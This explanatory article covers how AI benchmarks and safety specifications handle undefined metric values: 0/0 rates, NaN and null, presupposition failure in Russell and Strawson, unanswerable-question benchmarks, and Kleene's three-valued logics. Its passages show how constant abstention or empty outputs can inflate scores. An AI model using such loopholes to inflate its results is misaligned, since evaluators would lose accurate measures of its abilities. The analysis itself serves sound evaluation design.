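# Handling undefined metric values in AI benchmark scoring and safety specifications

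## What it means for a metric or a condition to have no value

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It consists of a set of tasks or questions and a metric, which is the rule for turning what a system did on those tasks into a number, called its score. *BetterBench* (2024), a study of benchmark quality, adopts a definition that also requires a research community to take up the test as its common basis for comparing methods. *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common language for writing benchmarks, defines a benchmark more formally as a program (what goes in and what has to come out), a scoring function and a dataset. Many published scores are averages. According to NIST, the US standards institute, evaluators often compute accuracy as the mean of the scores on all the questions.

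A safety specification states what a system must or must not do, precisely enough that someone can check a record of the system's behaviour against it. An example is "The agent asks permission before every risky action". The check produces a verdict rather than the number a metric would produce. Machine-readable checklists in computer security are similar. NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* lets an organisation select the rules that matter for a given machine and requires a recorded result for each one. Besides pass and fail, Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner*, which documents a tool that reads such checklists, lists "error", "not checked" (the rule contains no check to run) and "unknown" (the scanner cannot find the thing it should examine).

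The definitions of metrics and specifications do not cover every case. A metric's value is undefined when its definition assigns no number to a case. Its definedness condition is whatever must hold for a number to exist, such as a nonzero denominator. Evaluators must still enter something in the results table when the value is undefined. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the full set of procedures in an evaluation, including which items to include and how to score outputs. The rule for handling undefined values belongs in that protocol, though evaluators often set it only in code that few people read.

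### Three ways to end up without a value

Most undefined values in benchmarks come from dividing by zero. The equation a/b = x means that x · b = a. If a and b are both zero, every number x satisfies the second equation, so there is no arithmetic reason to prefer one. If b is zero and a is not, no number satisfies it.

Most benchmark rates count a part of a whole, such as correct answers among attempted ones. When the whole is empty, the part is empty too, so the rate can only be 0/0, and a result like 3/0 would point to a bug in the counting. Precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, is one such rate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) notes that when a model makes no positive predictions, some people score precision as 0, some score it as 1 and others leave it out.

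A ratio can take the form a/0 only if its numerator and denominator measure different things. For example, if an agent spends $40 and solves nothing, its cost per solved task is 40/0. Unlike 0/0, this result has a direction. Cost per solved task rises as an agent solves fewer tasks for the same money, so it is reasonable to place 40/0 beyond the worst finite cost. The log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to what actually occurred, can also be infinite. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) points out that this happens when a model predicts an outcome with complete certainty and is wrong. An infinite score can't be usefully averaged with finite ones, but it clearly belongs at the worst end of the scale.

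The zero is sometimes harder to spot. The same paper describes a comparison of prediction methods in which one method, on certain datasets, discarded all its predictors and so gave every case the same prediction. The researchers could not calculate the calibration slope, which measures how much outcomes rise as predictions rise, because the predictions had zero spread. They substituted the largest slope they had seen under the same conditions, as a cautious estimate.

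The mean of an empty set is also 0/0, because its sum and count are both zero. *EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, measures whether a character looks the same from one shot to the next, but there is no pair of shots to compare when a character appears in only one. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports the problem in working code. The official scoring program for ConditionalQA, a question-answering benchmark, divides by zero whenever one of its scoring categories contains no included questions.

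A metric that requires all items in a set to meet a condition can also lack a meaningful value when the set is empty. This is easier to overlook because, in logic, a condition on all members of an empty set counts as true. *AbstRAG* (2026) describes a system that searches documents for evidence. One of its metrics gives a claim 1 if all the required passages appear among the top results and 0 otherwise. The paper's written policy is to treat the metric as undefined for claims with no required passages and exclude them, but its table of metric definitions counts such claims as satisfied, which gives them full marks. The reported comparison on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, covers 322 cases, but only 209 of the SciFact claims that the paper evaluated are labeled "supported" or "refuted". The claims with too little evidence therefore seem to have stayed in the comparison, contrary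 to the written policy.

Finally, a metric may have no value because it reports how often one thing happens given another, and the other never happened. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so if B never occurs, the calculation divides by zero. In *AbstRAG*, for example, a search system can revise its own instructions, and a "preserved-case rate" measures how many previously solved cases remain solved after a revision. If the system accepted no revision, the rate has nothing to measure. *AbstRAG* labels such a case "structurally inapplicable" and excludes it from that metric, but still counts it towards the others.

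### An agent that takes no risky actions

Suppose a tester judges an AI agent by the share of its risky actions, such as deleting files or sending money, for which it asked permission first. If the agent takes five risky actions in one test and asks before four of them, the rate is 4/5, or 80%. In another test it finishes its work without taking any risky actions, so the rate is 0/0, which is undefined.

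| Entry in the results | What a reader will probably conclude | What the entry hides |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | The agent took risks and never asked | It took no risks; the entry matches that of an agent with no requests in five risky actions |
| 100% | The agent reliably asks | It has never asked; the entry matches that of an agent with five requests in five |
| No entry | Nothing, or that nobody ran the test | The test ran and the agent completed it |
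| "Not applicable (0 risky actions)" | The question did not come up | Nothing, but the reader has no number to rank by |

The numbers 0 and 1 here are substitutes that somebody entered where the metric had no value. A tester who writes 100% may be thinking that the agent did nothing wrong, and one who writes 0% may be thinking that the agent has given no evidence of asking. Both thoughts are true, but neither is about the rate the metric measures. The number of risky actions without permission is a valid metric that exists in every completed test, and in this one it is 0. The number of times the agent demonstrably asked is also 0. Reporting those counts separately takes one more column and avoids presenting either as a rate.

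Leaving the agent out distorts the arithmetic least but loses the most information, unless the tester also reports how many cases went into each figure. *SWE-Prometheus* (2026), a benchmark for improvements to software repositories, reports this count for every aggregate because two identical scores may rest on very different numbers of applicable measurements. An 80% that comes from five risky actions deserves less trust than an 80% from five hundred, and "0 risky actions" is the extreme case.

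### Five cases that score files merge

A log may contain no risky actions for several reasons. The agent may have found a safe way to do the job. The logging software may have failed halfway. The test environment may have crashed before the agent could do anything. Or the task may have been simple arithmetic, with no risky actions available. In each case, a script that computes the share of risky actions the agent asked about first gets 0/0. If the script records that as 0, these runs get the same score as runs in which the agent took risky actions and never asked.

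| Case | In the example | Is there a value? | What would supply one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True zero | Five risky actions, no requests | Yes, 0% | Already there |
| Undefined value | The test ran to the end with no risky actions | No | Only a new test, or another metric |
| Missing value | Risky actions took place, but the record of requests is lost | Yes, but unknown | Finding the record or grading again |
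| Invalid run | The test environment crashed at the start | Not yet | Repairing the environment and running again |
| Excluded by design | An arithmetic task, which the tester exempted in advance | No | A change to the benchmark |

The distinction between an undefined value and a missing one matters most, because it determines whether more effort can help find the value. A missing value is a fact that the tester failed to observe. The tester can look for the lost record or estimate the value from similar cases, and the estimate will be right or wrong. When a value is undefined, there is no correct value to find or estimate. If a metric is undefined because the agent took no risky actions, better logging would only confirm that it took none. A longer test might well provoke some, but the resulting value would apply only to the longer test, and the value for the original test would still be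 undefined.

Standard repairs for missing data therefore do not work for undefined values. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) lists several repairs for when a method fails on some repetitions of a benchmark comparison, including inserting the worst possible value or the mean of the successful repetitions. Each makes some sense if the failed repetition would otherwise have produced a number. For the agent without risky actions, the mean would estimate a quantity that does not exist. The paper also notes that many benchmark authors do not say how they handled missing values, so a reader often cannot tell whether anyone made this mistake.

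In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a metric has no value or the measurement failed to capture it. A computer with limited precision may store a probability very close to 0 as exactly 0, which makes the log score infinite. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* describes this case as hard to classify. Storing more decimal places would give a finite score, so the problem is in the measurement. The paper also suggests that undefined metrics may often go unreported because researchers quietly switch to a metric that works.

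Several recent benchmarks distinguish a true zero from a case where the metric does not apply. In *SWE-Prometheus*, a repository without a releasable package may get no packaging score, but one that declares a package which then fails to install gets a bad score. *Relic* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, counts a measured failure as zero passes and keeps it in the denominator, and reserves "NA" for rates that are inapplicable or have a zero denominator. *HandWorldBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models simulate hands in motion, excludes some cases by design. Its hand-shape category covers only human hands, so a robot hand gets no score there and is not penalized. If a metric does apply but there is no usable observation, the main results record a zero.

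There is less agreement about invalid runs, partly because it is often unclear whose fault they are. Daniel and colleagues give no score to an output in the wrong format or to a run that broke off, but they count both as zero in the overall average so that a system cannot gain by failing. They do this even when the company hosting the model caused the failure. A faulty record in the dataset, however, stops the whole run and does not count against the system. Another team, He and colleagues, drops failed computations from the mean and reports how many there were. A crash therefore lowers a system's average under the first convention but not under the second. Both teams document their conventions carefully.

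A missing answer can also be ambiguous when the correct response is to give no answer. The official ConditionalQA scoring program dropped absent entries from the denominator, and in a controlled test that used made-up inputs rather than a real model's output, leaving out a prediction preserved a perfect score. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* revised the program so that, on an unanswerable question, an explicit empty answer can earn full credit and an absent entry earns zero. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests how well systems copy fields out of business documents, instead gives credit for a field that is blank in the document whether the system marks it as empty or omits it. A system that stopped early would therefore earn credit for blank fields it never reached.

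### NaN and null

One common way for software to record the absence of a number is NaN, short for "not a number", a special value in the standard computer format for decimal numbers. Under that standard, 0/0 produces NaN and 40/0 produces infinity, although some programming languages halt with an error in both cases. A sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, unless the software skips such entries, as some data-analysis tools do by default. Comparisons involving NaN also give unexpected results.

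Null is more general than NaN and means only that a field holds no value. It is the usual choice in result files because JSON, a text format that many evaluation tools use for storage, has no way to write NaN. The reason a value is missing tends to get lost, since a null from 0/0 looks the same as a null from a crash. In *ExtractBench*, a null in the system's output can also be the correct answer.

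A null therefore needs to be stored with information about why the value is missing. Daniel and colleagues attach a status to every result, so that "valid, score 0" and "execution error, score null" remain distinct even though both add zero to the total. *Relic* keeps separate fields for whether the metric applied, whether the denominator was valid and whether the run finished. He and colleagues store each metric as a value with three counts: items evaluated, items that failed and items skipped for good reason. If an agent faced ten tasks and took risky actions in seven, and the grader failed on one of those seven, the entry would hold the average over six tasks and the counts 6, 1 and 3. If no items were evaluated, the value is empty, not 0. This format still merges two of the five cases, because the skipped count includes both tasks that the tester exempted in advance and tasks in which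 the agent could have taken a risk but did not.

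## Presupposition failure and questions that have no correct answer

Philosophers debated a version of the 0/0 problem long before benchmarks existed. Their usual example is "The present king of France is bald". France has no king, so the sentence may be false, or it may be neither true nor false. A tester who must choose between entering 0 and entering "not applicable" faces much the same choice.

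### The king of France

The German logician Gottlob Frege discussed such cases in *On Sense and Reference* (1892). He distinguished the sense of a name, what it expresses, from its reference, the thing it stands for. "Odysseus" has a sense, because readers understand it, even if no such man lived. Frege took the reference of a sentence to be its truth value, and he held that the reference of a whole depends on the references of its parts. A name without a bearer therefore leaves its sentence without a truth value, though the sentence still expresses a thought.

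Frege did not want such gaps in a formal language, so he stipulated a reference for descriptions that lacked one. In Russell's examples from *On Denoting* (1905), "the king of France" would stand for the null class, which has no members, and "the only son of Mr. So-and-so", said of a man with several sons, would stand for the class of all his sons. Russell conceded that this might cause no logical error but called it "plainly artificial". A scoring program that enters 0 for 0/0 also assigns a value by stipulation.

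Russell's own solution was to deny that "the present king of France" stands for anything by itself. He rewrote "The present king of France is bald" as three joined claims: at least one person is now king of France, at most one person is, and that person is bald. The first claim is false, so the sentence is false. *Russell on Definite Descriptions* explains that, on this view, the sentence works more like "Some people are bald" than like a sentence about a named person.

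Russell observed that the king of France would appear neither in a list of bald things nor in a list of things that are not bald. Yet by the law of excluded middle, either "The king is bald" or "The king is not bald" must be true. He answered that "The king is not bald" has two readings. It can mean that France has a king who is not bald, which is false. It can also mean that France has no bald king, which is true. Only the second reading contradicts "The king is bald", so the law holds.

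Russell applied the same treatment to arithmetic. He read m − n as "the number which, added to n, gives m", and unless exactly one number fits, he counted every direct claim about m − n as false. The same reading works for division. No number fits 40/0 and every number fits 0/0, so neither expression picks out exactly one number, as "the" requires. *Bisequent Calculi for Neutral Free Logic with Definite Descriptions* (Indrzejczak and Petrukhin, 2024) calls both kinds of description "improper" and illustrates the second with "the author of *Principia Mathematica*", a book with two authors. If a model attempts no questions, then on Russell's analysis "Its error rate is 0%" and "Its error rate is 100%" are both false.

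The British philosopher P. F. Strawson replied to Russell 45 years later. *On Referring* (Strawson, 1950) starts from the idea that people refer to things by using expressions, and that the same expression can succeed on one occasion and fail on another. France had a king in 1700, so anyone who said "The king of France is wise" then said something true or false. To describe an object, a speaker must first pick one out. If the speaker fails to do so, the question of truth or falsity does not arise, as *Strawson on Referring* puts the argument. The speaker implies that there is a king but does not assert it, according to a summary of the article from the publisher John Benjamins.

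Strawson's claim was narrower than Russell's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* presents him as arguing that Russell's theory doesn't fit some uses of "the", and that no single account covers them all. His point about occasions also fits metrics well. An error rate has the same definition in every test, but whether it has a value depends on what the model did in that test.

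### The negation test

*Stone-Type Representations and Dualities for Varieties of Bisemilattices* (Ledda, 2018) states that a sentence A presupposes B if B is true in every possible situation where A is true or false. This suggests that we can find a sentence's presuppositions by looking for what both it and its ordinary denial require. "John is a bachelor" and "John is not a bachelor" both require John to exist, so his existence is a presupposition. His being unmarried is not, because only the first sentence requires it.

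Frege had already used this reasoning. Someone who says "Kepler died in misery" takes for granted that the name "Kepler" stands for somebody. If the speaker were also asserting this, Frege argued, the denial would have to be "Kepler did not die in misery, or the name 'Kepler' has no reference". But people who deny the sentence say only that Kepler did not die in misery, so they take his existence for granted too.

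A model's test report might contain the sentence "The model's error rate on attempted questions fell". Both this sentence and its denial, "The model's error rate on attempted questions did not fall", require an error rate for the earlier test and another for the later one. The definedness condition is that the model attempted at least one question in each test. Suppose the model got 10 of its 50 attempted questions wrong in the earlier test, for an error rate of 20%.

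| Later test | "The error rate fell", on Russell's analysis | On Strawson's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 40 attempted, 4 wrong (10%) | True | True |
| 40 attempted, 12 wrong (30%) | False | False |
| None attempted | False | No truth value |

The test also shows that the sentence does not presuppose an earlier error rate above zero. If that rate had been 0%, it could not have fallen, so the sentence would be false and its denial true.

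One weakness of the test is that "did not fall" has Russell's two readings. Somebody could say, "The error rate didn't fall, because the model didn't attempt anything", without presupposing that there is a later error rate. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by comparing "fell" with "rose or stayed the same", since both clearly require two error rates.

### What each analysis does to a score sheet

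Russell's analysis fits a score sheet with only two possible entries, "Yes" and "No", while Strawson's requires a third. On a two-entry sheet, a model that attempted nothing gets "No" under "Did the error rate fall?", and so does a model that got worse. Adding columns for "Did it rise?" and "Did it stay the same?" would distinguish them, because the model that attempted nothing would get "No" in all three, and a reader could infer that there was no rate to compare.

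The choice also affects totals. Suppose a company tests ten models twice. The error rate falls for six and rises for three, and one model attempts nothing in the second test. On Russell's analysis, the rate fell for six models out of ten, or 60%. On Strawson's, if the company counts only the claims that have truth values, the figure is six out of nine, or 67%. The share for which the rate "did not fall" is 30% or 40% on Russell's analysis, depending on how one reads the denial, and 33% on Strawson's.

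The best objection to Russell is that he treats a mistake about whether something exists as a mistake about what it is like. Someone who hears that the king of France is bald will normally answer that France has no king, not that the king has hair. A "No" on a score sheet can mislead readers similarly. In *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, Tensmeyer recounts Russell's response that how to use the word "false" is "purely a verbal question", and largely agrees that Russell's theory does not depend on how the word is used. Russell can still say which of the three parts failed, so his theory loses no information. But this defense helps a score sheet only if the sheet records the parts, and most sheets with a yes-or-no column don't.

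Russell argued against truth-value gaps with an example from *The Tempest*, in which a king believes that his son Ferdinand may have drowned. The king might say, "If Ferdinand is not drowned, Ferdinand is my only son". Russell pointed out that this would remain true even if Ferdinand had drowned and "my only son" referred to nobody. So a sentence can have a truth value even if it contains a description that refers to nothing. Evaluation rules often have the same form, as in "If the model attempted any questions, its error rate on them was below 10%". A defender of gaps can reply that the second half of such a sentence can lack a truth value without the whole sentence lacking one. Three-valued logics differ on whether this is possible because they have different rules for combining sentences.

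Some simpler sentences are also evidence that a failed presupposition does not always leave a sentence without a truth value. "The exhibition was visited yesterday by the king of France" sounds plainly false, since a complete list of visitors would settle it. Strawson came to accept this example, explaining that the sentence is about the exhibition, whereas "The king of France is bald" is normally about the king. The same explanation works for test results. "Model A is on the list of models whose error rate fell" is false if Model A attempted nothing, because the list exists and Model A is not on it. In a report about Model A alone, there is no error rate for "Its error rate fell" to describe. A yes-or-no entry is therefore reasonable for a list of improved models but misleading in a profile of one model.

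Formal logic can accommodate either side. Indrzejczak and Petrukhin distinguish "negative" free logics, in which simple claims about nonexistent things are false, from "neutral" ones, in which they are neither true nor false. Even in the neutral logic they study, a statement that something exists is always either true or false. For the error rate, the corresponding statement is "The model attempted at least one question". It is true or false on every account, so a score sheet with a column for it works for both sides.

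### Building questions that have no answer

Questions also have presuppositions, and as Ledda notes, a question may not arise if one of its presuppositions is false. "Why did the king of France resign?" has no correct direct answer, so the useful response is to reject the premise.

Two early question sets, CREPE (2022) and FalseQA (2023), tested whether language models would do this. CREPE uses real questions from an internet forum, in which annotators identified false presuppositions and wrote corrections. For FalseQA, people deliberately wrote questions with false premises, explained what was wrong, and wrote revised versions with true premises.

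Newer benchmarks often remove the correct answer and leave the question unchanged. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic, using language models for most of the work. Each question has two versions. One offers the correct answer, three wrong answers and the option "I abstain from answering". The other replaces the correct answer with a fourth wrong one, so only abstaining earns credit. The source paper still answers the scientific question, but the task's presupposition that one of the listed answers is correct is now false.

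This design works only if the wrong answers are actually wrong. A finding that holds in one part of the Arctic may fail in another, so a careless replacement could be true. Wilcox and colleagues kept a wrong answer only if the source paper contradicted it under the conditions in the question, and excluded claims the paper never mentioned. However, the checks were automatic and no expert reviewed a sample, so nobody knows how many supposedly unanswerable versions have a defensible answer.

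A third kind of benchmark includes requests for things that are not there. *AgroVG* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a system a farm photograph and asks it to draw a box around every object that fits a description. When nothing fits, the system should return an empty list under the standard prompt, and any box counts as an error. Ten experts screened the images, but an object still counts as absent if it is missing from the benchmark's annotations, so a system that found a weed the annotators had overlooked would lose credit.

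These benchmarks reward different responses. A model that corrects a false premise explains what is wrong with the question. A model that returns an empty list is claiming that the picture contains no such object. "I abstain from answering" gives no reason, so in the Arctic test a model that recognizes that all four options are wrong and a model that has no idea pick the same option.

Wilcox and colleagues tested eight recent models, including ChatGPT Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, three times on each version of each question. When they removed the correct answer, the abstention rate rose by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (from 36.1% to 46.9%) and ChatGPT Astra (from 63.0% to 74.1%). ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the correct answer was available and abstained in only 1.5% of cases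 when it was not. Most of the abstention in this test therefore reflects a model's general tendency to abstain rather than recognition that the correct answer is missing. The experiment used a single prompt and one narrow subject, so the rates may not carry over to other tasks.

Wilcox and colleagues say that training models to reason can make them more inclined to force an answer to an unanswerable question. They cite AbstentionBench (2025), a broader test with many types of unanswerable question, as evidence.

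### One accuracy or separate scores

The simplest way to score a mixed set is to give one point for a correct answer where there is one and one point for abstaining where there is none. Wilcox and colleagues call the result ACC:

ACC = (N₁ + N₅) / N

Here N₁ is the number of correct answers, N₅ is the number of abstentions when no listed answer is correct, and N is the number of valid responses. ACC is defined for any model that gives at least one valid response. But it mixes two abilities, and the benchmark's designer decides in what proportion. If a share p of the cases have no answer, the combined score is

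S = (1 − p)A + pE

where A is the share of answerable cases the model gets right and E is the share of unanswerable cases in which it correctly abstains. A program that always abstains has A = 0 and E = 1, so it scores exactly p.

In the Arctic test, p is about one half, and the program that always abstains would score 0.50. Only one of the eight models scored higher. The values of A below are approximate, calculated from the published ACC and abstention rates, and the last two rows are hypothetical.

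| Model | ACC | A: correct when an answer is available | E: abstains when none is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 0.541 | about 34% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.458 | about 45% | 47% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.298 | about 58% | 2% |
| Always abstains | 0.500 | 0% | 100% |
| Knows every answer, never abstains | 0.500 | 100% | 0% |

ACC gives the same score to a program that has no knowledge of the subject and one that has complete knowledge of it but can't recognize when no option is correct. It also ranks ChatGPT Astra far above ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, although Sol chose the correct option much more often when there was one. That ranking depends on p. If both models kept the same A and E, Sol would score higher on any test where fewer than about a quarter of the questions lacked a correct option.

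A more elaborate summary does not necessarily fix this. Wilcox and colleagues also report an F1 score for abstention, which is the harmonic mean of two rates:

precision = N₅ / (N₃ + N₅)

recall = N₅ / (N₂ + N₄ + N₅)

N₃ counts abstentions when a correct option was available. N₂ counts wrong answers when one was available, and N₄ counts wrong answers when there was none. A program that always abstains has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667, higher than the best real model's 0.618. Abstention precision is undefined for a model that never abstains, because the denominator is zero. Accuracy on attempted questions is 0/0 for the program that always abstains.

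The rise in abstention between the two versions is harder to exploit. It is zero for both imaginary models in the table, because neither changes its behavior when the correct answer is removed. A model that abstained on every question with no correct answer and on no others would show a rise of 100 points. The rise does not measure whether the answers are right, so it should be reported with A.

The share of unanswerable cases can be much higher than one half. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested ways to make language models abstain on 50 items, of which 40 called for abstention. Accuracy gave equal credit to correct answers and correct abstentions, so a score of 80% would have been uninformative, since refusing everything would have earned it. Three older OpenAI models scored between 50% and 70% on their own, and Hintsanen's combined method reached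 96% to 98%, which beats constant refusal. In a second test, all 100 items called for abstention, so constant refusal would have scored 100%. Hintsanen acknowledged that this test measured only whether the models abstained, and published results for each type of item in the first test. The combined method got 90% of the answerable items in that test right.

*AgroVG* uses both scoring designs. For boxes, the main score is the average over all queries of

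F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct boxes, FP the number of boxes that match nothing and FN the number of objects the system missed. If there is no target and the system returns no boxes, all three are zero and F1 is 0/0. Li and colleagues set it to 1. If the system does draw a box when there is no target, the formula gives 0 without any convention. They also report Empty Accuracy, the share of target-absent queries for which the system returned nothing.

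Of the 1,288 box queries in the test set, 199 have no target. The third column below shows the main score without them, calculated from the published results and query counts.

| System | Main score, all queries | Queries with a target only | Empty Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.3978 | about 0.33 | 75.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.3963 | about 0.36 | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 0.2227 | about 0.09 | 97.5% |
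| Florence-2-Large | 0.2019 | about 0.24 | 0.0% |
| Always returns nothing | 0.1545 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1505 | about 0.03 | 79.9% |

Without the target-absent queries, the smaller InternVL model would take first place from the larger one, and DeepSeek-VL2-tiny would fall well behind Florence-2-Large, which never returned an empty list when it should have. A program that ignores the photograph beats GPT-4o on the main score. A reader therefore can't tell from the main score whether a system did well by finding weeds or by returning empty lists. These results don't make 1 the wrong substitute value, since a farm robot should leave a field alone when it contains no weeds.

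The convention also applies only to this way of averaging. If the evaluation program instead adds up the boxes from all queries and calculates a single F1, a correct empty list earns no credit because it adds nothing to any of the three counts.

For a second task, in which systems mark the exact pixels of an object, Li and colleagues calculate the main quality scores only on queries with a target. They separately report Empty Accuracy, the share of target-absent queries for which a system correctly returns nothing. The separate scores clearly show the trade-off. SAM 3 had an Empty Accuracy of 93.4% but an average overlap of only 0.116 with the objects that were present, while LISA-13B had an average overlap of 0.318 and an Empty Accuracy of 7.6%.

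Separate scores do not solve every problem, because an empty result can have more than one cause. Li and colleagues treat a missing or unreadable reply as an empty list so that format failures count against a system, but this works only when the picture contains a target. If there is no target, the failed reply gets full marks in both the main score and Empty Accuracy. A system that produced only unreadable text would also score 0.1545. The evaluation program logs missing and malformed predictions, so a reader with the released files could distinguish systems that found nothing from those that failed to give a readable reply.

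## Kleene's three-valued logics and their rivals

When a model attempts no questions, the second half of the rule "If the model attempted any questions, its error rate on them was below 10%" has no truth value. Whether the whole rule has one depends on how "and", "or", "not" and "if" treat a third value, U, alongside true (T) and false (F).

### The truth tables

The logician Stephen Kleene described two ways of adding U in *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952). He was studying algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question about a number but may run forever on some numbers. In his weak tables, a compound is U whenever any part of it is U. In his strong tables, which he first published in 1938, a compound is T or F whenever its defined parts are enough to determine which. For instance, if p is T, then "p or q" is T whatever q is.

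The logician Dmitry Bochvar had already published the weak tables in 1938 to deal with paradoxes such as "This sentence is false". According to the Open Logic Project's *Kleene logics*, he gave such sentences the value U and read it as "meaningless". If part of a sentence is meaningless, it is natural to call the whole sentence meaningless too. Bonzio and Zamperlin (2024), in *Modal Weak Kleene Logics*, therefore call this third value "infectious".

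Middle Kleene logic evaluates a compound from left to right and stops when it has an answer. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined "p or q" as an instruction to answer T if p is true and otherwise to answer with the value of q. If evaluating p fails, there is no answer, so U here means that the evaluation failed. C and many other programming languages treat "and" and "or" this way. Blomet (2025), in *Split Interpolation*, cites the linguist Stanley Peters for using the same truth tables to explain presupposition.

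Negation is the same in all three logics. It swaps T and F and leaves U as U. The other tables are:

| p | q | p and q: strong | middle | weak | p or q: strong | middle | weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| T | U | U | U | U | T | T | U |
| T | F | F | F | F | T | T | T |
| U | T | U | U | U | T | U | U |
| U | U | U | U | U | U | U | U |
| U | F | F | U | U | U | U | U |
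| F | T | F | F | F | T | T | T |
| F | U | F | F | U | U | U | U |
| F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F |

The logics differ in only four of the nine rows, where one part is U and the other would be enough to determine the result. "If p then q" doesn't need its own table because it means "not p, or q".

When the model attempts nothing, "The model attempted some questions" is F, so its negation is T and the rule about the error rate has the form "T or U". The rule is then T in strong and middle Kleene logic and U in weak Kleene logic. Russell's sentence about Ferdinand, "If Ferdinand is not drowned, Ferdinand is my only son", works the same way. A defender of truth-value gaps can therefore agree with Russell that the sentence is true, but only by rejecting the weak tables.

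The Open Logic Project explains Kleene's two sets of tables by imagining that a separate procedure computes the value of each part of a formula and may never finish. If a computer must finish both procedures before it combines the results, it never produces an answer when either one runs forever, which gives the weak tables. If it runs both at once, it can stop as soon as one of them determines the answer, which gives the strong tables.

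Kleene let U in the strong tables mean either that a statement has no value, or that we do not know its value or have chosen to disregard it. A statement whose value is unknown may still be true. The strong tables can therefore handle both undefined and missing values, but a U in the output does not show which kind it came from.

### A reactor without coolant

Yakhnis, Yakhnis and Winter (1996), in *Software with Partial Functions*, illustrate the choice with a nuclear reactor cooled by liquid sodium. Two of them worked on command and control software at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The reactor must shut down if the ratio of heat to coolant flow is too high. It must also shut down if a mechanical failure stops the flow altogether. Together, the two conditions are:

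heat/flow ≥ limit, or flow = 0

(The paper's prose says that the ratio "exceeds" the limit, while its formula says "at least". The difference matters only when the ratio equals the limit.)

At zero flow, the ratio test divides by zero and is U, while the zero test is T. The value of the whole condition depends on the logic and, in one case, on the order:

| Logic | Ratio test first | Zero test first |
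|---|---|---|
| Strong Kleene | T | T |
| Middle Kleene | U | T |
| Weak Kleene | U | U |

The correct answer is T, since the zero test exists to handle this case. Under the weak tables, adding the zero test has no effect, because whenever it is true, the ratio test is U and makes the whole condition U.

Yakhnis and colleagues put the ratio test first in their written requirement and the zero test first in their C code. They interpret "or" by the strong tables in the requirement and by the left-to-right tables in the code. This is sensible, because C evaluates from left to right, whereas the meaning of a requirement should not depend on the order of its halves. But a proof connecting the requirement to the code then has to use both versions of "or".

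Their method also shows how ordinary two-valued software can handle U. For each compound, the software first works out whether the compound has a value. If D(p) stands for "p has a value", the rules for "or" are:

- Strong: D(p or q) = (D(p) and D(q)) or (D(p) and p) or (D(q) and q)
- Middle: D(p or q) = (D(p) and D(q)) or (D(p) and p)
- Weak: D(p or q) = D(p) and D(q)

D is always true or false, so these formulas need no third value. With the ratio test first, D(p) is false at zero flow, while D(q) and q are true. Only the strong rule has a clause for this case. Once the software has confirmed that the compound has a value, it can substitute any number for heat/0 and calculate as usual, because the number cannot affect the result.

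A simpler remedy is to avoid the division. Writing the requirement as "heat ≥ limit × flow" gives it a value at zero flow, where it is true for any heat of zero or more. Yakhnis and colleagues dismiss this as an "ad hoc" solution because it works only for this condition. That is a good reason to look for a general method, but an engineer with one condition to write should probably prefer the version that is never undefined.

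In practice, the effect of the wrong order depends on how the program stores numbers. Dividing an integer by zero typically crashes a C program, which is the behavior middle Kleene logic describes. A program that uses floating-point numbers gets infinity for any positive heat, so it shuts the reactor down as it should.

### Why order matters in ordinary language

Linguists call the question of how compound sentences inherit presuppositions from their parts the projection problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* compares two examples. "If Mary has stopped smoking, then she can run the marathon" presupposes a past smoking habit. "If Mary used to smoke, then she has stopped smoking" does not, because its first half allows for the possibility that she never did.

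Suppose Mary never smoked and can run a marathon. Then "Mary has stopped smoking" is undefined (U), so the marathon sentence has the form "U or T" and the other sentence has the form "T or U", where T means true.

| Sentence | Strong | Middle | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Mary has stopped smoking, then she can run the marathon | T | U | U |
| If Mary used to smoke, then she has stopped smoking | T | T | U |

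Only middle Kleene logic distinguishes the two sentences, as we do intuitively. The strong tables make the marathon sentence true even though its presupposition fails, and the weak tables leave the other sentence without a value even though nothing seems wrong with it.

Other sentences fit middle Kleene logic less well. "Either the error rate fell or the model attempted nothing in the second test" sounds fine with its halves in either order. If the model attempted nothing, middle Kleene logic gives U for the original order and T for the reverse, while the strong tables give T for both. Ordinary usage therefore does not clearly favor one logic.

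### Supervaluation

If a log file is lost and nobody knows whether an agent asked for permission, "The agent asked" and "The agent did not ask" are both U. Strong Kleene logic then evaluates "The agent asked or it did not" as "U or U", which is U, even though the sentence is true whatever the agent did.

Supervaluation gets this right. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced it in the 1960s for sentences about things that do not exist. It fills the gaps with every combination of T and F and works out the compound each time by the ordinary two-valued tables. The compound is T if every result is T, F if every result is F, and U otherwise.

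| | p | not p | p or not p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap filled with T | T | F | T |
| Gap filled with F | F | T | T |
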